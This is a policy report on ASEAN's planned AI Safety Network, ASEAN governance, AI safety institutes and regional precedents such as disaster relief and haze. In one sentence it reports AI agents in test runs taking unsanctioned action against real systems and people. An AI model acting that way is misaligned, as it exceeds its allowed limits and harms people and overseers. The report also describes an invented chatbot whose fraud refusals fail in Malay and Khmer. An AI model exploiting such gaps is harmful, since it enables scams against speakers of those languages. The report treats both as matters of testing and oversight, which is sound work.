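# The ASEAN AI Safety Network and AI safety cooperation among middle powers

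## Regional AI safety bodies, AI safety institutes and middle powers

The ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe, is a voluntary arrangement through which the eleven states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) plan to cooperate on the risks of artificial intelligence. Their leaders declared it on 26 October 2025. Other countries have made similar efforts, alone or in groups, and most are in the same position of using powerful AI systems but building hardly any. The most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for other products, come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that other countries have to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax.

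A government in that position has little say in how a company makes a model. It can still find out how the model behaves, warn its neighbours, set conditions for local users and complain to the company. Doing all of this alone is expensive for a small state, which is the usual argument for cooperation.

### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN was founded in 1967 and has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Their combined population is 700 million, according to the chair's statement from ASEAN's May summit (ASEAN, 2026). Timor-Leste applied in 2011 and, according to *Forging a New Era* (ASEAN, 2025), joined on 26 October 2025, the same day ASEAN's leaders declared the AI network.

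The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) bases ASEAN's decisions on consultation and consensus (Article 20). In practice a proposal passes when no member objects, so Laos has the same power to block a decision as Indonesia. If consensus fails, the summit of heads of state or government may choose another way to decide, but the summit consists of the same eleven states. Article 2 adds the principle of non-interference in one another's internal affairs. That principle would be an immediate obstacle for a regional AI body that wanted to inspect how a member's police use face recognition.

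Article 5 obliges members to pass whatever domestic laws the Charter requires, but the Charter has no clause for suspending, expelling or fining a member that fails to. Serious breaches go to the summit, and Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus* points out that it is unclear whether the summit must also decide these cases by consensus. If so, the offender can veto the response. The Secretary-General, who runs ASEAN's permanent staff, can monitor and report on how members carry out decisions but cannot compel them to comply.

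ASEAN's leaders can still withhold an honour from a member without calling it a penalty, as they did with Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. Myanmar was due to chair ASEAN in 2026, but the Taipei Times (2023) reported that the Philippines had agreed to take that year instead, and that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr gave no reason for the change.

One way around a reluctant member is the "ASEAN minus X" formula, under which willing states go ahead and the rest join later. The Lowy Institute's *ASEAN minus X* recommends using it more widely as an alternative to consensus. However, Article 21 of ASEAN's Charter provides for the formula only for economic commitments, and members need a consensus to use it. Others have proposed voting, though the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Counterpoint Southeast Asia #5* describes some members' worry that they would not all have an equal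 say in such a reform. Change does not look close, as the Cebu Protocol of 8 May 2026 altered only the Charter's list of members, flag and emblem (ASEAN, 2026). The protocol was the Charter's first amendment, according to Thai PBS World's *Timor-Leste to chair ASEAN in 2029*, and it takes effect only once all eleven members have ratified it.

The ASEAN chair rotates every year among member countries in alphabetical order. The chair presides over the summits and the main ministerial councils and represents ASEAN abroad. Malaysia held the position in 2025 and the Philippines in 2026. The Philippines handed over to Singapore for 2027 on 17 November 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *Singapore unveils ‘Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships’ as ASEAN 2027 theme* (2026). Thailand follows in 2028 and Timor-Leste in 2029. A project that starts under one chair therefore depends on the interest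 of the next. ASEAN's policy on Myanmar suffers from this, because each chair appoints its own special envoy. The current envoy told DVB (2026), a Burmese news outlet, that the Philippines would prefer a long-term envoy who remembers what happened before.

Every ASEAN member pays the same annual contribution to the ASEAN Secretariat, so Timor-Leste owes as much as Singapore. This probably keeps the common budget near what the poorest members can afford, so a new body that needs more money will have to seek it from its host country or outside donors.

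### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists its work as research, model evaluation and international coordination. Other governments then opened their own institutes, and in 2024 these bodies formed an International Network. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* names ten founding members, of which only Singapore is in Southeast Asia.

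In an evaluation, testers write tasks or requests for a model, score its answers by a rule they fixed beforehand, and compare the score with a limit, a human's score or an earlier model's. Some evaluations measure ability, such as "human uplift" tests of how much further people get with a dangerous task when they have the model's help. In red-teaming, testers play attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. Institutes also develop and exchange methods. In April 2024, the British institute, now the AI Security Institute, agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff.

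Safety institutes generally lack a regulator's powers to demand documents, order changes, impose fines or keep a product off the market, as All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes. Thurnherr (2025) explains in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the institutes therefore depend on good relations with AI companies for access to models, and that a company worried about its secrets may withhold whatever the law does not require it to disclose. If an institute shared everything with its foreign partners, companies could soon give it less information.

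There is a decent case for AI safety institutes without enforcement powers. A government can set one up without waiting for a law, and engineers may talk more freely to testers who cannot fine them. But if a test goes badly, the institute can only publish or advise, and someone else has to act. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the places they studied lacks the power to act on its own findings; the European Union's AI Office is the exception. In an ASEAN network of such institutes, neither the institutes nor ASEAN itself could compel anyone to act.

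### Who counts as a middle power

"Middle power" is an old term in diplomacy, and scholars have never agreed on what it means. They have variously defined it by military and economic strength, regional influence, conduct in international institutions, or whether a state's own diplomats use the label. The *Middle Powers Intellectual Framework*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, reserves the term for countries that have placed themselves between the United States and China without fully committing to either, which would exclude a treaty ally such as Japan. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2018, applied the term in the context of AI to generally prosperous, technologically advanced countries of modest size, such as Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea.

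The term "middle power" now has two competing uses in AI policy. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Anton Leicht uses it for the most advanced economies apart from the United States and China, such as Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Leicht asks what these countries can offer in return for access to AI built by others, so it makes sense to select them by economic strength.

Schwab and colleagues instead define an AI middle power as any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By published estimates, neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere has done so. They drop the wealth test because it leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting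 some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the study's sample. The London think tank Chatham House uses the term similarly, for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how it develops.

The choice of definition matters a good deal in Southeast Asia. A definition based on wealth includes Singapore but excludes most of its neighbours, while one based on position could also include Indonesia, Vietnam and ASEAN as a bloc. Singapore is the only ASEAN state among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues include. Laos and Timor-Leste would be hard to call middle powers under either definition, but each has a full vote in ASEAN, which is one. From here on, "middle power" has the wider sense of a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has enough market, regional or diplomatic weight to influence how people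 use and govern AI.

These states all depend on American or Chinese AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that this exposes their economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere, but advises them against trying to build everything at home.

### Four things a regional body could do

A regional body could pool testing expertise, pass on incident reports, align standards and represent its members abroad. An example helps show what each would involve, though its company, gang and figures are all invented. Suppose an American company sells a chatbot throughout Southeast Asia. The chatbot refuses to write messages impersonating the recipient's bank in English, but often complies in Malay and in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. A gang in a third country notices and uses it to write to thousands of people in Cambodia and Malaysia.

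In this scenario, Cambodia's digital ministry has plenty of Khmer speakers but nobody who has run an evaluation, while Singapore's institute has experienced evaluators but lacks Khmer speakers. Together they write 300 fraudulent requests, translate them, put them to the chatbot in English, Malay and Khmer, and have native speakers judge the answers. The chatbot refuses 95% of the requests in English, 60% in Malay and 35% in Khmer. These results are much harder to dismiss than a handful of screenshots. The testers need no special access because the chatbot is already on sale, but they would need the company's consent to test an unreleased model.

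Thurnherr counts evaluation standards and testing software among the things that institutes can share at little risk. Detailed test methods are riskier to share, since a list of requests that beat a model's safeguards is as useful to criminals as to testers. Testing also takes skill to do safely. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the British institute disclosed nineteen events, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A chatbot that only writes text is less risky to test, but a ministry with no testing experience would still benefit from borrowing staff who have learned from earlier mistakes.

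Meanwhile the Malaysian police have forty complaints about fake bank messages and a Cambodian bank has a dozen. Neither knows about the other, or about the chatbot. A channel for incident reports would connect them if they agreed on what to report. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A $400 loss to one family probably would not qualify, though the same loss to several thousand families might. However, Schwab and colleagues found that existing rules lack a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. A regional channel that copied those rules would miss this fraud. A possible model for a regional channel is ASEAN's computer emergency response team, launched in October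 2024, through which members are to share information about cyber threats.

Without a common standard, each country might ask something different of the company. Malaysia might want a test in Malay, Singapore might want a certificate, and Cambodia might want nothing. A common standard could require the chatbot to refuse fraudulent requests in every official language almost as often as in English, and set out how to measure that. According to Thurnherr, this sort of agreement gives companies one set of requirements instead of several that might conflict, and they gain less by moving to the country with the weakest rules. In ASEAN, the standard would most likely be a guide with no legal force. It would start to matter when a regulator with the power to enforce it adopted it, for example if a central bank let banks buy only chatbots that pass.

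Someone also has to take the results to the company, and perhaps to the US government. A letter from Cambodia alone is easier to ignore than one sent on behalf of ASEAN's 700 million people. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western countries and large companies dominate AI rule-making and often sideline the priorities of poorer regions. They count the AI strategies of ASEAN and the African Union as a countertrend. Article 41 of ASEAN's Charter commits members to work towards common positions in external relations. But a common position needs consensus, and a member that hopes to host the company's next data centre may want a softer letter. ASEAN's chair also rotates every year, so if the chair signs the letter in November, another country will hold the position when the reply arrives.

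These jobs require very different amounts of agreement. Two willing governments can start testing together without waiting for the other nine, but a joint protest requires all eleven. Whichever of these jobs a regional body does, arresting the gang still requires police, and ordering the company to repair the chatbot still requires a regulator with legal authority. Both belong to the member states, so what a country can do at home limits what it gets out of a regional body as well as what it can contribute.

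### When a promise counts as practice

Governments announce far more cooperation than they carry out, and the text of a declaration doesn't show whether they will follow through. In this report, a commitment counts as practice when it has a responsible body, staff, money, a written procedure and a record of use. This test was devised for this report. It doesn't come from a treaty, and none of the bodies discussed has agreed to it.

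Suppose that, after the chatbot affair, ministers announce a regional channel for AI incidents. A responsible body would be a named office with somebody in charge, so a promise that "members will share information" would not be enough. Staff and money means people whose job is to run the channel, with a budget that outlasts the current chair. The written procedure sets out what the Cambodian bank should report, to whom and within how many days, and what the recipient should do next. The record of use shows what has gone through the channel, for example that the office received 31 reports and passed on 28. An office that has the other three but no record may be ready, but nobody yet knows whether it works.

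ASEAN measures progress by counting the activities that officials have finished. At the May 2026 summit, its leaders welcomed a completion rate of 87.4% for their economic blueprint for 2025. This is a reasonable way to track a long work programme, but it counts a task such as publishing a guide as complete on the day of publication, whether or not anyone reads the guide.

This measure is unfair to new bodies, which may have no record simply because they opened last year. It can also miss confidential work, because institutes keep some results private to protect their access to models. The lack of a public record is therefore only weak evidence that nothing happened. Evidence that a channel is used also doesn't show that it succeeds, since it could handle a hundred reports without preventing any fraud.

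## The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN had published three non-binding documents on AI before its leaders declared a safety network. The network is largely an attempt to help members act on them.

### The Guide and the Roadmap

ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the first document, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, in Singapore in February 2024. The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World describes it as a practical guide for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI for commercial and non-military purposes. It also includes recommendations for governments, meant to keep national rules compatible so that companies do not have to start again in each country. *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, called the Guide relatively business-friendly and noted that ASEAN had avoided the contentious subject of data sovereignty, meaning how far a state controls data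 from its own territory.

The Guide covers only "traditional" AI, which roughly means systems that sort, score or predict, such as a program that helps a bank decide who gets a loan. It therefore offered little help to ministries worried about chatbots. The digital ministers addressed this gap in January 2025 by approving an expanded guide on generative AI, which produces text and images. They also approved the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for governments, which runs from 2025 to 2030. In the *Special Address at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn (2025), described the expanded guide and the Roadmap as practical tools for member states, and the original Guide as a baseline standard.

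This baseline is voluntary. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) points out that ASEAN's AI guides cannot override national law, and that each member can adopt as much of them as its capacities allow. A country with a well-staffed digital ministry can turn the Guide into local rules. A poorer country may not have the staff to do this, even with a second guide and a roadmap.

Participants in the 2024 meeting also decided to set up a specialised group on AI governance. This seems to have led to the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance, where officials from the member states now handle the subject. ASEAN therefore already had one body for AI when Malaysia proposed a safety network a year later, and the relationship between the two has been a problem for the network ever since.

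### Malaysia's proposal

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced at the ASEAN digital ministers' meeting in Bangkok in January 2025 that Malaysia would lead the creation of an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Malaysia was then starting its year as ASEAN's chair. The network was at that point meant to promote safety research, responsible adoption of AI and common standards across the region, according to *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025), a commentary from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia.

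The ministers endorsed the project at the same meeting. Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members through a centre within MyDIGITAL Corporation, a Malaysian government agency. The centre belongs to the World Economic Forum's network. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) calls the study extensive but gives none of its findings.

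Malaysia also made the network one of its Priority Economic Deliverables, the results that a chair hopes to achieve in its year. This gave the project a powerful sponsor and a target date, the leaders' summit in Kuala Lumpur that October. It also encouraged Malaysia to settle for terms that all members could sign by then and to postpone the difficult questions of funding and powers.

### What the leaders agreed

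ASEAN leaders adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network on 26 October 2025. In its opening lines, they reaffirm a shared interest in unlocking AI's potential while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025). It is a political declaration, and the Centre for International Law's *CIL ASEAN News Update* (2025) lists it with leaders' declarations on food policy and money laundering from the same summit.

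CADE, a project that follows digital policy on behalf of civil-society groups, details the network's clauses in *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The network is voluntary and non-binding and respects national sovereignty, so members can skip any or all of its activities without breaking a rule. This probably made consensus much easier to reach, because a government that disliked the idea could let it pass without taking on any obligations.

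The network's functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines, and support the development of national and regional safeguards. In the example of the chatbot that helps a gang write fake bank messages in Khmer and Malay, Singapore could use the network to share a test method with Cambodia, and the two could work on a safeguard for banks. But the network could not make the Malaysian police hand over their forty complaints. Its listed functions also don't give it testers of its own, which is a big difference from a national AI safety institute.

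The network has a modest place in ASEAN's hierarchy. It supports the Working Group on AI Governance and the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting, in which senior civil servants prepare decisions for the digital ministers. If the network's staff noticed that a chatbot was much less safe in Khmer than in English, they would presumably report this to the Working Group, which might pass it to the senior officials and then to the ministers. Each government would still decide for itself whether to act.

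The Declaration names as partners other ASEAN bodies, civil society, universities, industry, and ASEAN's dialogue and development partners. Dialogue partners are outside states, such as Japan or the United States, that have formal standing cooperation with ASEAN. CADE emphasizes the inclusion of civil society, which ASEAN could easily have left out. However, the governing council that Malaysia planned for the network would consist of ASEAN senior officials, so a campaign group that wanted the network to examine police use of face recognition would have to persuade them.

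The leaders left ministers to define an operational framework and a "sustainable funding model" for the network. Malaysia, as lead proponent, coordinates the next steps and must submit a formal proposal to the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting for endorsement. This proposal matters more than the Declaration because it should settle who works for the network, what they do and who pays them.

CADE's account lacks several things that would give the network some force. It mentions no duty to test AI models, before or after companies release them, and no duty to report incidents to the network or to other members. A firm duty of either kind would be hard to reconcile with a voluntary arrangement. The account also mentions no budget, which is consistent with the instruction to ministers to find a funding model. It includes a next step, Malaysia's proposal, but no date by which the network must open,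 so a delay would not breach anything the leaders are known to have signed.

### Promised dates and what followed

In Kuala Lumpur in August 2025, before the leaders adopted the Declaration, Kao looked forward to the network's "formal establishment by early 2026". The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) gave the same date for an initial rollout. The plan became more specific after the summit. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) said Malaysia would present its formal proposal to the digital ministers on 15 and 16 January 2026. Once they endorsed it, a headquarters would open in Malaysia early in the year, with a dedicated secretariat to run the network and the council of senior officials to direct it.

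After the digital ministers met in Hanoi that week, Gobind announced that they had endorsed the Declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as reported in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). ASEAN's leaders had already adopted the Declaration three months earlier, but under the plan the network still needed the ministers to approve its detailed proposal. Public accounts leave it unclear whether they did. In Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026), Gobind still described the network in the future tense, as a platform that "will serve" to strengthen cooperation on capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards.

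The ministers' Hanoi declaration gave the network a supporting role. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*, the ministers wanted the Working Group to lead collective safety efforts and mentioned the network as an example of a mechanism through which members could cooperate. In a joint text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ministers and Japan also name the Working Group first, agreeing to cooperate on AI safety through it and through other initiatives, including the network.

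By then the Philippines had taken over as chair. AI remained a priority, as the US-ASEAN Business Council had expected, but the emphasis moved from safety to helping small businesses use AI. In the chair's statement from the May summit in Cebu, ASEAN's leaders welcomed a Philippine proposal for an AI hub for small businesses and looked forward to an AI summit in September and a leaders' declaration on AI-powered business growth. The statement's paragraphs on digital policy do not mention the safety network. Rotating the chair every year commonly carries this risk, but Malaysia remained the network's lead proponent after its term ended.

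The official deadline for establishing the network then slipped from early 2026, the date given in the August 2025 speech, to the end of the year. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, delivered in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, Kao (2026) said the network would be "formally established within this year". Much of the passage on the network repeats the earlier speech almost word for word, including the claim that this is the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network.

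There appears to be no public report that leaders launched the network at their November 2026 summit in Manila, an obvious occasion to do so, or that anyone had launched it by early December. Malaysia did raise AI at the summit, calling for stronger cooperation between ASEAN and China on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

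Malaysia's proposal may still need the digital ministers' approval. They met in February 2024, January 2025 and January 2026, so their next regular meeting will probably be in early 2027, after Kao's revised date. If their approval is needed and they don't give it between meetings, the launch will fall in Singapore's year as chair. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in June that the priority would be to get more small businesses, workers and governments using AI, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Teo also promised investment in shared resources such as language models and "governance toolkits". A safety network would be well suited to distributing the toolkits, if it exists by then.

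### Status in December 2026

As of early December 2026, ASEAN AI Safe has a political mandate and a host city, but its only known legal basis is the non-binding Declaration. ASEAN can give a body more formal status by listing it as a sectoral body in Annex I of its Charter. According to the May chair's statement, the ASEAN Coast Guard Forum was still finalising its terms of reference and a concept paper so that it could become a sectoral body. The leaders also welcomed the completed terms of reference for a committee on business identification numbers. No terms of reference for the AI network appear to be public.

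The network does poorly on the five-part test for operational practice. The Malaysian digital ministry, which is in charge of preparing the network, is the closest thing it has to a responsible body. The secretariat and governing council that should take over exist on paper, but there is no public record of a director, staff or a first council meeting. There is also no public record of a budget, a donor pledge or an agreed cost-sharing formula. There is no published work plan or written procedure, so a ministry with an incident to report would not know whom to contact. The network has not opened, so it has no record of use.

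Some of this may already exist, since a ministry can recruit people and draft a budget without announcing it, and ASEAN officials often circulate papers for months before outsiders see them. But Malaysia publicised the feasibility study, the Declaration and even the choice of city, so it would probably have announced the secretariat's opening too. The network was most likely still in preparation, with a few weeks left before its second deadline.

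A delay of most of a year is not a serious failure for an arrangement among eleven governments that decide by consensus. The revised promise is more worrying because it covers only formal establishment. Officials could meet it by holding a ceremony on 30 December, even if the network still had no money and no work to do.

### The case for the network

Supporters of the network point to the region's uneven expertise. Singapore has a safety institute, while most of its neighbours have little experience of testing AI models. MyDIGITAL presents the network as a way for members at different stages to take part in the same programmes, with outside partners helping with training and research. Malaysia may soon have more to contribute, because in July 2026 it announced a national AI safety institute that will do testing and red-teaming, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National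 AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*.

Singapore and Cambodia can already work together without a network, but a permanent secretariat would make this easier. It would help someone in Phnom Penh know whom to call and give someone in Singapore a reason to spend a week on the request. It could also keep the test questions and translations so that Laos would not have to start from nothing. This work alone would justify a modest budget.

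The network could also give weaker members a baseline to work from. ASEAN Foundation research published in February 2026 found uneven institutional capacity across the region and pointed to the limits of separate national approaches, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). In Vietnam, almost 90% of students and about 82% of educators reported using generative AI, but only about a quarter of the students had received formal training. These figures are good evidence that use has run ahead of preparation, but weaker evidence for a safety network, because the survey covered students, teachers and parents, who might benefit more from an ordinary course on AI. ASEAN also already has a baseline in the Guide. Weaker members lack help in applying it, such as a model contract for buying AI systems, a short list of tests, or an expert on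 loan for three months.

The third argument concerns influence abroad. In the August 2025 speech, Kao cited a United Nations advisory body's finding that 118 countries, many of them poorer, were not part of the main international efforts to govern AI. A network that had collected test results from several members would have specific findings to present to AI companies and foreign governments.

However, the members would first have to agree on the message, and they have different relationships with the countries that build the models. Kao suggested in Shanghai that closer coordination between ASEAN and China could help ensure that AI governance is "shaped not only by the largest powers", but China is itself one of the two largest. A shared position is more plausible on narrow technical matters, such as how well chatbots' safeguards work in Southeast Asian languages, where members have less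 reason to take sides.

### Objections and replies

The network's scope has been vague from the start. Within weeks of the proposal, ISIS Malaysia was raising questions about the nature and scope of AI safety institutes in general, and official descriptions since then have not clarified the network's scope much. In July 2025 the plan was for the network to promote "ethical innovation" and institutionalise safety protocols, according to the Bernama report *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative* (Anuar, 2025). In August Kao linked it to a consensus that AI must not surpass or replace humans. By January 2026 Gobind was talking about regulatory preparedness. Covering everything from online fraud to AI that surpasses humans would require far more staff than anyone has proposed to hire.

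Supporters can reply that getting eleven signatures required a vague mandate, and that the secretariat can choose a few things to do well. This is reasonable if someone makes that choice, and Malaysia's formal proposal is the place to make it. A modest first project, such as a shared set of test questions in five regional languages, would do more to settle the network's priorities than another definition of AI safety.

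The lack of resources is a harder problem. Translating 300 fraudulent requests and paying native speakers to judge the replies costs little by government standards, but someone also has to pay an organiser's salary every year. That will probably be Malaysia or an outside partner. Malaysia has an obvious interest in paying, since the network was its idea and it is the host. But a secretariat funded by one government will find it difficult to publish anything that embarrasses that government, and relying on foreign donors or AI companies would create the same problem. A mix of funders would reduce it, and may be what the leaders meant when they asked for a sustainable model.

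The network also overlaps with existing ASEAN bodies. The Working Group handles AI governance. Another working group covers online scams, and in ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) the digital ministers agreed to develop regional recommendations through it. A regional computer emergency response team handles cyber threats. A fraud that used a chatbot could fall under any of the three. Other organisations are also moving ahead without the network. In November 2026 the region's banking associations endorsed the next phase of a project on a common approach to AI governance, and the Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026) reports that they will align their roadmap with the Working Group. They also agreed to hold their workshops on digital fraud twice a year instead of once.

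The official reply is that the network will support these bodies, not compete with them. This is partly right, because a full-time secretariat could run evaluations, which is hard for a working group of officials with other jobs. But the secretariat would need technical staff to do so. If it mainly organises meetings, it will duplicate what the Working Group and the bankers already do.

Modern Diplomacy argues that voluntary arrangements are no longer enough. It calls on ASEAN to explore a binding agreement because AI's effects cross borders and members differ so much in readiness, and it cites the 2002 treaty on haze pollution as an example of members accepting obligations. ASEAN can negotiate binding texts, as it has with its Digital Economy Framework Agreement. But an AI treaty would need the consent of the same governments that agreed only to a voluntary network, and it would oblige states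 to do things that several of them cannot yet do. For example, a duty to report AI incidents would have little effect in a country where no office collects them. If the voluntary network opens, helping members set up such offices would be a sensible first step towards a treaty.

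## How other ASEAN bodies have put commitments into practice

Modern Diplomacy cites the 2002 haze treaty as a precedent for a binding AI agreement, but smoke from Indonesian fires still spread across the region in 2026 despite the obligations members had accepted. ASEAN's disaster relief centre is also based on a treaty and has a far better record, while its computer emergency response team is already running drills without one. These examples suggest what an AI safety network might become and how much its legal form will matter.

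### Disaster relief

The ASEAN Coordinating Centre for Humanitarian Assistance on disaster management, or AHA Centre, coordinates relief after storms, floods and earthquakes. It is based on a 2005 disaster management agreement, which The Jakarta Post's *How growing ASEAN leadership helps the region manage disasters* (2025) describes as legally binding. The agreement took effect in 2009, and members set up the centre in 2011, six years after signing. By 2025 the centre had responded to 48 disasters, or three to four a year, according to the ASEAN Secretariat's *AADMER Work Programme 2026-2030* (2025).

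Members signed the agreement seven months after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 230,000 people. In the AHA Centre's annual report for 2024, *From Response to Resilience*, the centre's director, Lee Yam Ming, says the tsunami led to both the agreement and the centre.

The tsunami explains why governments acted when they did, but it does less to explain why they still use the centre fifteen years after it opened. The terms for sending aid probably matter more. Joanne Lin, of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, points out in The Straits Times' *Why has ASEAN struggled to tackle haze and what can countries do* that aid can go in only at the request or with the consent of the affected country. A government therefore gives up very little sovereignty when it asks for supplies such as tents, and nobody blames it for a natural disaster such as a cyclone.

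The centre's response to the December 2023 floods in southern Thailand was a fairly small operation. Heavy rain began on 22 December, and the centre issued its first update five days later. It then worked with Thailand's disaster department to send out more than 7,000 family kits and 4,000 hygiene kits from a stockpile it already kept in the country.

Cyclone Yagi, in September 2024, was a much bigger disaster: the storm and monsoon rains killed 701 people in five countries and affected more than five million. The AHA Centre sent liaison teams and relief goods, and some of its responders joined Lao officials and UN staff to assess two flooded districts. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Lee and a team flew in while there was still time to find survivors, according to The Star's *How Asean’s humanitarian centre played a vital role after Myanmar earthquake* (2025). Myanmar's military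 rulers had already lost their turn as ASEAN's chair, but that did not prevent cooperation on relief.

By the end of 2024 the centre could call on 422 trained responders in addition to its own staff, and it sent out more than $2 million worth of relief that year. Members pay into a disaster fund, but outside partners support important parts of the work. The Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund's *20th Anniversary of ASEAN Agreement on Disaster Management and Emergency Response (AADMER)* lists Japanese support for the response teams, the relief stockpile and a training programme for managers. Some outside support is temporary, such as a four-year European Union project that ended in February 2024.

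The members' disaster officials form the AHA Centre's governing board, which meets twice a year and approves its work plan. They also have written procedures for requesting and offering help, which they rehearse in a regional exercise every two years. The centre therefore meets all five parts of the test for operational practice.

### Haze

Southeast Asia's haze is smoke from forest and peatland fires, mainly in Indonesia. The ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution commits members to prevent and monitor the haze and limit its damage. Members signed the treaty in June 2002 and it took effect in November 2003, which is quick by ASEAN's standards.

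However, the haze treaty took effect without Indonesia, where most of the smoke starts. According to ASEAN's list of ratifications, Malaysia ratified it in December 2002 and Singapore a month later, but Indonesia did not until October 2014. Indonesia deposited the document in January 2015, so the treaty did not bind it for the first eleven years. Ratification didn't solve the problem, as there was a severe haze crisis later in 2015. ASEAN missed its target of a haze-free region by 2020 and has set a new one for 2030.

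Part of the problem is that members face no penalty for breaking the treaty. The Straits Times explains that ASEAN has no power to impose one, and that members settle disputes through consultation or negotiation. The principle of non-interference also makes governments reluctant to pressure one another in public.

Controlling how land is used is harder. Burning is a cheap way to clear it for plantations, and only Indonesian authorities can inspect a plantation in Sumatra or prosecute its owner. *Transboundary Haze Pollution in ASEAN is a Shared Responsibility at all Levels*, by Moe Thuzar, attributes the difficulty of implementing the haze treaty to Indonesia's decentralised government and weak coordination between its agencies. A minister in Jakarta may therefore be unable to keep a sincere promise to stop the fires.

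Singapore has tried to get round this with its Transboundary Haze Pollution Act of 2014, which allows action against companies whose fires abroad pollute Singapore's air. After the 2015 haze, Singapore sent notices to six Indonesian companies, and in 2016 a court warrant against a company director set off a diplomatic dispute. Singapore said that Indonesia had not provided the information it requested. Singapore's environment minister, Grace Fu, told parliament that satellites have improved but that identifying who lit a fire still requires official records from the host country, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore will work with ASEAN members to establish haze centre* (2026).

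In the 2026 season, warnings came early, but preventive measures did not keep haze from reaching Singapore. Singapore warned its neighbours in May, and in July five governments, including Indonesia's, described their preventive measures and promised to stay vigilant. A regional monitoring centre in Singapore grades the risk from zero to three. Berita Harian's *S’pura perkukuh kerjasama tubuh pusat penyelaras jerebu serantau sempena pengerusi Asean 2027* (2026) reports that the centre advised moving to level two on 3 August and to level three on 26 August. Unhealthy air reached Singapore nine days later, and from 5 October it lasted for 18 days in a row.

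The warnings came in time but did not prevent the fires. Simon Tay, who chairs the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, told The Straits Times, "We have become much better at tracking fires than preventing them." Singapore offered help with firefighting and cloud seeding on 16 October, and three days later Indonesia replied that it could manage without foreign assistance. Malaysia said on 21 October that Indonesia had agreed to accept Malaysian help.

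The treaty also provided for a coordinating centre, which still isn't operating after 24 years. In 2015, members accepted Indonesia's offer to host it. President Joko Widodo inaugurated it at the ASEAN summit in September 2023, according to *ASEAN agree to establish transboundary haze coordination and control centre*. But the centre needed a separate agreement, which in December 2024 still lacked signatures from Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines, as The Star reported in *Indonesia pursuing transboundary haze control centre plan; Asean to play main role* (2024). Members finished signing in May 2025. Indonesia opened an office for the centre in 2026, but its environment minister told Antara (2026) that official operations could not begin until ratification.

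Six members must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. CNA's *ASEAN chief highlights unusually extensive haze talks* reports that only Vietnam, Singapore and Malaysia had completed their domestic procedures by mid-November 2026. The host country had not. The haze centre has been opened twice but has not started work, which is a good reason to be careful about any announcement that ASEAN AI Safe has been "formally established".

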